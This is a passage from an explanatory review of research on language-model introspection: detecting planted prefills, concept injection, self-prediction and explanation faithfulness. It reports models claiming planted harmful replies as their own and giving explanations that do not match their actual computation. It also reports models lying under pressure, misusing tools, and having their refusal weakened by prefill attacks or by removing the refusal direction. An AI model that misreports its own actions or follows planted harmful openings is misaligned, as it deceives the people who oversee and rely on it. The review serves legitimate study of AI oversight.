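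To get rid of such differences, the researchers took existing conversations and either left an earlier assistant turn alone or replaced it. When asked, several of the 14 models could tell original turns from replaced ones. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. People can still give an altered history to models that no longer accept prefilled openings, and Opus 4.5 had been worst at detecting whole planted turns.

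### Harmful words

A model might be better at recognising planted text when the text leads it to answer a request it would normally refuse, since that answer is so unlike its usual behaviour. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested this on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion weights in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). They planted openings in the models' replies to 1,085 harmful requests, let the models continue, and then asked each model, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant to say that.

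Where the planted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the resulting reply as intended in 25.3 percent of cases on average. They also claimed some of their untouched replies and disowned others, so Nguyen and colleagues measured what they call the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | untouched reply) − P(claim | reply with planted opening)

A model that always says "I meant it" or always apologises has a gap of zero. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7 percent of the replies with planted openings. Models with 3 or 4 billion weights had small gaps or claimed more of the planted replies than of their own.

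It is debatable how many of these claims were false. Someone else had planted the opening, but the model wrote the rest, sampling each word from its own probabilities given the text so far. The accurate answer would be "I didn't mean to start that way, but I did write what followed," rather than "I meant it" or "it was an accident." The models faced the same difficulty as a loan model that draws "refuse" by chance and then writes a letter defending the refusal.

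A large gap is ambiguous too. The untouched reply to a harmful request is typically a refusal, so a model could score well by endorsing refusals and disowning harmful text, without knowing where either came from. The models' explanations are consistent with this. Llama models mostly said the reply had broken their guidelines, Gemma models mostly blamed a failure of their safety protocols, and Qwen models mostly said only that they hadn't intended it.

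Other researchers had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single pattern in the activations. To test the connection inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues then altered six models so that they could no longer produce this pattern. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six. In four of them, it shrank mainly because the altered model labeled more of the harmful replies as its own. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

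However, removing a random pattern also narrowed the gap in several models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal pattern. Some of the loss may therefore occur because the ability is delicate and any disturbance weakens it. The clearest result is from Gemma-3-27B, where removing random patterns left an average gap of 17.6 points and removing the refusal pattern left a gap of 2.4 points.

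Results with harmless planted text differed between model families. Over the full set of requests, Qwen3-14B had a gap of 42 points for harmful openings and almost none for harmless openings of the same length that were unrelated to the request. It was apparently responding to whether the content was acceptable. The two larger Gemma models did at least as well with the harmless openings, so they can't have relied on harmful content. They may have relied on the opening's irrelevance, which any reader could notice.

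The wording of the question also mattered. When the team asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not anyone had. Yet they had disowned many of the same replies when asked if they had meant them. The two answers are compatible, since a person can say something they didn't mean without anyone interfering, but in these conversations someone had interfered. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did better on the tampering question, with gaps of 24 and 27 points.

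Training improved the models' answers to only one of the two questions. The team trained nine models to claim their untouched replies and disown replies with planted openings. On requests kept out of training, the gap between how often the models claimed each kind of reply grew in every model with at least 8 billion weights, mainly because they claimed more of their own replies. The training didn't include the question about tampering, and the three models that had shown any difference between the two kinds of reply on that question got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's gap dropped from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the training method. If the models had learned to check the origin of their words, they should have been able to use that check for both questions, so they seem to have learned only how to answer the one they were trained on.

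The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a planted harmful opening. Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because the same weights produce both the original reply and the later admission. They recommend checking a model's output with an independent filter instead of relying on the model to report that someone has compromised it.

### How much is "that was me" worth?

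Suppose a company asks its model about every disputed message, and the model detects 35 percent of planted messages and never disowns one of its own. When it says "not me", it is right. When it says "that was me", the answer could come from a message it wrote or from one of the 65 percent of planted messages that it misses. If q is the share of messages that someone planted, d the share of those that the model detects, and f the share of its own messages that it wrongly disowns, then

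P(own | "me") = (1 − q)(1 − f) / [(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)]

If half the messages are planted, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65), or about 61 percent. If 1 percent are planted, it gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.65), or about 99.3 percent, but the model's answer adds little because the company could have been 99 percent sure without asking. The table gives the probability that a message is the model's own after the model says "that was me", for several of the detection rates that Wang and colleagues found in Opus 4.5.

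| Planted messages that the model detects | Half of messages planted | 1 percent planted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent | 99.0 percent |
| 9 percent | 52 percent | 99.1 percent |
| 35 percent | 61 percent | 99.3 percent |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 99.95 percent |

"Not me" seems to be much better evidence, but only if the model never disowns its own messages. Even if it disowns none of them in 652 trials, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 0.5 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. If 1 percent of 10,000 messages were planted and the model detected 35 percent of those, it would correctly disown 35 messages and could wrongly disown up to about 45 of its own, so more than half of its denials could be mistaken. To rule this out, the company would need many thousands of untouched messages that resemble the ones in dispute, including the failures that some models tend to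 disown.

The detection rate also depends on how much the planted text sounds like the model. Opus 4.5 detected none of the planted openings and earlier turns that sounded like it. Somebody who wants to frame the company's model, or to hide behind it, will try to write text like that. If they succeed, the model's answer "that was me" leaves the company as uncertain as before it asked.

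## What is a model reading when it reports on its internal state?

When a payment agent says it meant to write 940, its answer may come from the transcript, from phrases it learned in training, or from activations left over from before the payment. These sources are hard to separate in tests that use planted text, because the text usually contains clues. Concept injection avoids that problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

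### Four conditions and an injected thought

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report on its state must be accurate. The state must have caused the report (grounding), and that influence must not run through the model's earlier output (internality). Finally, the model must have registered something about its own state before putting it into words (metacognitive representation).

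The last condition rules out a case that can meet the other three. Suppose an experimenter boosts the activations for "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because the boost has made it the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and the boosted state caused it, but nothing in the network represented the fact that the model was thinking about love. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model detects an injected thought. An impulse to write "love" doesn't make "yes" more likely than "no", so a correct "yes" requires a further step. He treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and acknowledges that he has not found the representation itself.

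For the main test, he made patterns for 50 random words and told Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts into them. To succeed, a model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer. The commercial models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

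Most trials failed. The model often didn't notice weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. With "vegetables" injected, for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the concept had clearly influenced its output.

Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also have claimed a detection only because that gave it a chance to mention the word, so he tried a prompt that let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18 percent. However, detection depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers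 from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a network that produce these answers, mainly in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. They found a group of features, which they call gates, that push the model to answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", each respond weakly to certain kinds of injection. For "granite", some of them are features for geological terms, while others respond to interjections and have no obvious connection with rock. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

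Interventions on the gates support this account. When the team reset the gates to their uninjected values during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. The same interventions on the features that most strongly promote a "yes" had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to answer "yes" largely because something suppresses a "no".

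Gemma acquires this default when its developers train it as a chatbot. Before that training, it reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one and about as often in trials with one, so its answers didn't show whether an injection had occurred. Macar and colleagues traced the change more closely in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. Reliable answers first appeared with preference training, which gives a model two replies to the same request and teaches it to favour the better one. When the team reversed the preferences, the model reported injections more often in trials without them than in trials with them. No particular topic in the training data was necessary, so the ability looks like a by-product of learning to tell better replies from worse ones.

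Training may also make models report too little of what they detect. Removing the refusal pattern from Gemma-3-27B raised its detection of injections from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the pattern from the same model almost eliminated its ability to disown planted harmful openings. Detecting an injection and disowning planted text therefore probably depend on different processes, which fits Lindsey's finding that they are sensitive to different layers.

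### Which of ten words did someone change?

Lindsey used another language model to judge free-form replies, as did Macar and colleagues. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by asking the model where a concept was injected. They give it ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them, or at none. The model must answer with a label or "none", and they take the highest-scoring permitted answer before the model has written anything, so it cannot use its own output as evidence. A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time.

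The table gives their results in percent. They tried digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled, and the first two columns of results are averages over all six versions.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" on untouched prompts | "None" on untouched prompts, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 89 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 63 | 13 |
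| Gemma-3-12B | 66 | 88 | 50 |

All three models did far better than chance at finding an injection. However, with shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported an injection in 26 of 30 prompts that had none. The accuracy figures also overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues first searched the English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best, then tested on concepts from that pool in prompts made of new words.

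The team then traced the answers to attention heads, parallel units that each draw information from earlier tokens in their own way. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers strongly affects whether the model reports any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the team replaced the gate heads' values with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still had the location. In another test, the team gave the gate heads values from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads values from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

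The circuit also helps to explain why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head gives each earlier position t a score

s_t = K_t · q / √d

where q is a list of numbers called the query, computed at the current position, K_t is the matching list, or key, at position t, and d is the length of each list. A higher score means that the head takes more information from that position. An injection alters the keys, but a large alteration has little effect on the score if it doesn't line up with the query. For the concepts that models located well, the main component of the alteration was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for those they located badly. Its projection onto the query was 1.2 to 1.8 times as large. Two internal changes of the same size can thus differ in how easily the model can report them.

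Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention contributed little to detection and that the calculations within each token mattered much more. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier word, so attention had to carry the information to the place where the model answers. Macar and colleagues based their procedure on Lindsey's, in which the injection continues into the reply.

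Zou and colleagues also made their injections very early, in the first layer of two models and the fourth layer of the third, at three to six times the strength of the original activation. Changing an activation this early is close to feeding the model a malformed word. As a check, they replaced the word with the name of the concept and injected nothing, and the models rarely picked out the replacement. The models were therefore unlikely to be reacting to the meaning of an out-of-place word, but an ordinary word at normal strength isn't a close match for such a strong injection.

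### Signals that fade before the answer

A clerk who asks an agent about yesterday's payment wants it to report a past state. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation by injecting a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. The researchers removed the injection before asking the model about it, so the model had to rely on stored activations.

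Qwen2.5-Coder-32B appeared not to detect the injections. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The team then applied the network's last step to its intermediate layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Around layer 60 of 64, injected and untouched conversations were easy to tell apart, and the probability of "yes" after an injection could approach 100 percent before falling sharply in the last two or three layers.

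More of the signal reached the answer when the team added a document explaining how stored activations carry information forward, along with a summary of Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. But the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A test that uses only one prompt could therefore easily underestimate or overestimate what a model can report.

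Qwen didn't seem to distinguish between kinds of change. It detected injections about as well when the prompt falsely claimed that someone had retrained its weights. Injections also changed its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Some of the effect may therefore be a general loss of confidence, although answers to the question about injections changed more, by up to 39 points.

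The team also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. They measured how much its choices revealed about the concept with a quantity called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here X is the injected concept and Y is the model's choice, read from one of the last layers. Their mutual information would be zero if the choices were unrelated to the injections, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model perfectly identified nine equally common concepts. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

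Some internal states may not be available for reporting. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study this question with their word-listing tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Macar and colleagues found a related pattern with a simpler measure. Concepts whose injected pattern pushed directly towards their own name tended to lie further along the direction that separates detected concepts from undetected ones. If that holds more widely, a state could affect a payment and still be hard for the model to report because the state isn't readily connected to any word.

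### An unusual state called "apple"

Lindsey required a model both to notice an injection and to name the injected concept, but the two abilities may be largely independent. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated his test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 54 percent of the injections at its best layer, counting only coherent replies. It named the correct concept in at most 14 percent of trials at any layer.

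When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. On this account, the models sometimes guess correctly because the injection is still active while they write, which makes them more likely to name the injected concept.

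To test whether detection and naming could vary separately, they replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier turn with the concept word. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. In a further experiment, Qwen named the concept correctly far less often when they stopped the injection before the reply. They are not convinced by the multiple-choice result of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, because a model may still be more likely to choose an injected concept without recognising it as injected.

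Even the detections may partly reflect a bias toward answering yes. At one layer and strength where the main test worked well, Qwen also said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16.3 percent of coherent trials. At many other layers, it reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself. Lindsey's ordinary yes-or-no questions would not have exposed this bias. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real at the layers where Qwen's claims about itself were clearly more frequent.

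If a payment agent could detect only that something was unusual, it couldn't tell the clerk whether it had been set to write 940 or 9,400. Lindsey's experiment with planted words gives some reason to expect that models can detect more than this, because the result depended on which concept he injected. Lederman and Mahowald's results don't explain that dependence, since they studied only what happens when a model is asked directly about injected thoughts.

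### Is noticing something odd a form of introspection?

In Lindsey's test, the model's state is unusual only in the trials with an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials.

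The models had no way to report an odd prompt when answering the question, so the team added that option. Llama then performed close to chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two kinds of intervention apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes may show only that the models are sensitive to irregularities in general. They accept that a model could probably learn the distinction with training, and that passing their test still wouldn't prove introspection in their sense.

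On one account of introspection, a model needs a state that represents another of its states, not just one that influences a report. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The program might be highly reliable and use information that no outsider has, but it would work like any other detector. Sentiment analysis also reads a model's hidden activations, and nobody regards that as introspection.

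Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused change is a form of introspective access. In their view, the report must depend on the change through an internal route and not be a direct translation of it. They cite their gate heads as evidence that the report isn't a direct translation, because the model could have the location available and still answer "none". On this view, noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. Similarly, a smoke alarm responds to smoke from burnt toast as well as from a house fire, which is an error only if the alarm is labelled as a fire detector.

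They also deny that their models respond to just any disturbance. When they injected random patterns of the same strength, the models located between 0 and 7 percent of them and reported injections no more often than on untouched prompts. But the comparison was uneven, because the team had chosen concepts that were easy to locate and hadn't selected the random patterns in the same way. The team also didn't test whether an odd prompt would fool the models, so the result doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' main objection.

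The reply is right about access, but it establishes less about intended outputs than it might seem to. An agent that notices an unusual state could usefully stop a payment and ask a human to check it. But its report would be poor evidence of which amount it had been set to pay, or of whether the cause was an injection or a badly worded invoice.

Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem in earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who had sorted short descriptions of behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations, then asked the model to predict the group of a new description from examples. The model did well, and seemed to do so by consulting its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input representations, before the network had processed them in context, and the classifier did as well as the model. When they randomised the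 labels behind the grouping, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, but the text may again have revealed the target. Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence and found the aquarium pattern in its activations, but the instruction had named the target. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) hid the target. They had four models write one fixed sentence 50 times and scored each attempt from its activations. The score rewarded a more positive internal reading of the sentence in some sessions, a more negative one in others, and nothing in particular in the rest. In many cases the reading became more positive regardless of what the score rewarded. Across three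 sets of sentences, some effects of the score were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

### Guessing the temperature

These experiments assume that introspection should give a model information that an outsider lacks. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition without that requirement. Under their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low. A high temperature can make the sentence stranger, which can lead the model to answer "high".

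Lindsey's internality condition excludes this case, because the influence runs through the output. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with the example of a patient whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. When he wakes, he reads the thermometer and says he has a fever. His answer is accurate and his fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

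Under one proposed definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with full access could eventually work out any internal state. A model would still have an advantage if it could report the state using much less computation than the outsider needed to analyze its activations.

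Song and colleagues tested Comsa and Shanahan's example by asking two GPT and two Gemini models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no more accurately than for other models' sentences, and did no better than guessing on either. The researchers conclude that the models were relying on general knowledge about text.

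However, temperature is unusually hard for a model to report. It is a setting in the software that draws the tokens, so the activations of a single forward pass don't contain it. The best internal clue would be how often the network had given the chosen words a low probability, and nothing in these tests suggests that the models used it. An intended output leaves a more direct trace in the activations, so failing the temperature test is only weak evidence that a model can't know what it intended to output.

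### Who would be doing the introspecting?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova thinks that even a reliable report from the right internal state would not be enough for introspection. Introspection gives someone knowledge of their own mind, so it requires a subject who has that mind. She argues that current models lack a lasting subject with the psychological continuity of a person. For instance, a chatbot may run on different machines for successive messages in the same conversation. She compares a model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which can read like introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

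This affects whether we should call the agent's report self-knowledge more than it affects whether the report is true. The bank could learn something from an accurate account of stored activations even if there was no one to have an intention. It would find it harder to rely on a promise to do better next time, because that seems to require someone who will still exist to keep it.

In a second argument, Zakharova grants that introspection may not need a lasting subject. The argument draws on the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's idea that people can't be wrong about whose state they are introspecting. If I see a bleeding hand in a crowded mirror, I may be wrong to think it's mine, but if I feel a pain, I can't wonder whether it's someone else's. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because it would reach the same judgment about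 another model's sentence.

That argument has less force against concept injection, where the model relies on more than public text. But a model that reads stored activations may still not be reading its own earlier state. After G. and Lindsey swapped a model's stored activations, it denied writing an answer that it had written. It arguably mistook a state from another run for its own earlier state. A defender of machine introspection could answer that people would make the same kind of mistake if someone could transplant their memories.

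Third, she argues that the light definition is too broad. Complex systems constantly monitor and regulate themselves, and we don't usually say that they introspect. Lindsey tries to mark the difference by requiring metacognitive representation, and Singh and colleagues try to do so by requiring states that represent other states, but nobody has a direct test for either. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a state that responds to many relevant kinds of abnormality, can be separated from the cue that usually triggers it, and affects more than the wording of a report. For example, the state that led a payment agent to say "I wasn't set to write that" should also make the agent hold back the payment.

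## Can a model say why it produced an output, or predict what it will do?

When the clerk asks the payment agent why it paid 9,400 pounds, it may reply that it included a late fee. This answer names a cause, so the bank can test it by deleting the late fee from the invoice and running the agent again. If the agent still pays 9,400, the fee made no difference. Researchers have run thousands of similar tests. They have also asked models to predict their own answers before giving them.

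### An explanation is more text

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the reply isn't really an explanation. The model runs again and produces more text, choosing each token to suit the request. Explaining the mechanism would require something like the training data, weights or activations behind the output. If the model can't consult any of these while it writes, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view the explanation is still unconnected to the mechanism. He calls these replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

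Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that the case was in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that chatbots warn users that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against what they said.

The argument holds only if its condition is true. A network uses its weights in every calculation but can't look them up, and it doesn't keep its training data in a form it can search. It can, however, use its stored activations. When G. and Lindsey swapped these, a model changed its verdict on its own text. So an agent that explains a payment in the same conversation has some access to the state in which it made the payment.

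That access is uneven because, in the usual design, each layer can draw only on what the same layer received for earlier tokens. What the network computes in its last layers is therefore available only to the last layers of later passes, which have few steps left to turn it into a report. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, suggests that a model may need to write a little reasoning before it can report on its late layers. She would still count the report as introspective if another model couldn't reconstruct it from that reasoning alone.

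A model may also have access to its earlier state and not use it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The method the model described is correct and would have given 95, but the network used a different one. The model learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the 1, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards correct answers. Ordinary training does little to make the explanation match the calculation. An engineer who believed the explanation would look for faults in a carrying step that the network doesn't have.

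### Training an insider and an outsider

One example can't show how often models know something about themselves that others don't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that most later studies have copied or criticised. They asked models, for example, what the second character of their output would be if they had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". To find out what it would have written, they gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation.

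They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict what Llama would do on kinds of prompts that neither had trained on. If the examples contained everything there was to know about Llama, the outsider should have done at least as well. The insider's advantage is

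A = P(Llama predicts Llama correctly) − P(GPT-4o predicts Llama correctly)

Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time, giving Llama an advantage of 16.7 points. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent, so the result wasn't just due to one model being better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one point in predicting itself.

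The trained models also had some knowledge of their own output probabilities. If a model asked for an animal would write "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that its second character is "a". On animal sequences, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in such predictions from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only answers at temperature 0, so they didn't include these probabilities. If a model's intended output is its whole probability distribution, this is some of the better evidence that a model can report what it intended.

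Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would write and then extracting its second character, all within one forward pass. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of their response, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. A payment agent may read several documents and call several tools before it pays, so it probably couldn't simulate the whole sequence either.

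Self-simulation also works out the answer from scratch, so the clerk could learn from it only what the agent would pay now, which she could find out by running the agent.

Binder and colleagues call the result evidence of privileged access in the version published in 2025, whereas the earlier abstract called it evidence of introspection. The change seems wise, since a model's advantage over outsiders doesn't show how it got its answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar advantage in more advanced models, on a benchmark intended to separate self-knowledge from outside inference. It also reports that the ability did not readily carry over between models or tasks.

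### Comparing a model with its twin

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models are so different, not because Llama has special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity. The most similar were versions of the open model OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

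They used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured how strongly a model preferred sentence S₁ to sentence S₂:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If the model consulted its own probabilities, its answers should have matched its own Δ more closely than its near-twin's. Across 21 open models, a model's answers did not match its own probabilities statistically significantly better than they matched those of its near-twins or of other models in the same family. The researchers found the same in a second experiment, which asked which of two words was the better continuation.

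The test is well controlled, but the question "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" is about English, so a model could answer it well by recalling what grammar books contain, without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models for the task. Before training, Binder's models did poorly too, with GPT-4o right about itself only 32.6 percent of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible if models can learn to use information about themselves that they don't normally use.

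### Which factors decided it?

Predicting a character is a long way from explaining a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer by giving models preferences and then asking about them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each shopper scored an option by

score = Σ_i ω_i x_i

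where x_i is the option's value on one of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and ω_i is a random number from −100 to 100 for how much the shopper cares about it. The training examples contained only the choices, never these numbers. Because the numbers were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help.

The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate how much importance it had learned to give each attribute. They then asked the model how much importance it gave each one, in separate conversations so it couldn't look back at its choices. The correlation between the model's answers and the estimates was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect straight-line match). For the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

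A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the true figures unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices may have taught a model to report matching preferences as a side effect, without the report depending on the decision. In either case, the models reported a standing preference, not what determined a particular purchase.

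Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help someone else predict the model. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. Another model sees the judgment and predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the reasons and once with them. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the gain from the explanation is

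G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of error it removes. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with gains between 11.0 and 36.5 percent.

Explanations from models in other families provided most of this help. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Across the five families, the models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so explanations from other families provided roughly 90 percent of the benefit. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the written reasoning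 that most of these models produce before answering, although Gemma 3, which doesn't write any, also had a small advantage.

Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it broke that principle and swerved into the men.

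Most of these predictions concern differences between cases that researchers took from existing datasets. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead started from odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code generates at random. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the code used the names "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused the error.

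Each experiment gave the researchers a question with a known answer: would this edit have changed what you did? They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves and, as Binder and colleagues had done, also trained each on the same number about the other. Each model answered questions about the other as well as the other did about itself. On both kinds of question, they came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the conversation but had no training on either model. The agent's explanation of the late fee might therefore be no better than a guess by a different model given the same invoice.

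### "I would never do that"

Before the bank lets an agent make payments, it may ask the agent whether it would ever pay a bill it hadn't checked. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested answers to questions like this. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often models gave in to pushback, misused tools or lied under pressure, among other behaviors. The models included some of the most advanced, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model how often it would behave in each way, and compared its answers with predictions of the same rates from several other methods.

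| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model as analyst, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
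| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general makes little difference, and with the exact questions the difference isn't statistically significant. A model with real self-knowledge should do clearly better when asked about itself, but a model's answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, probably from text about them, and repeat it in the first person.

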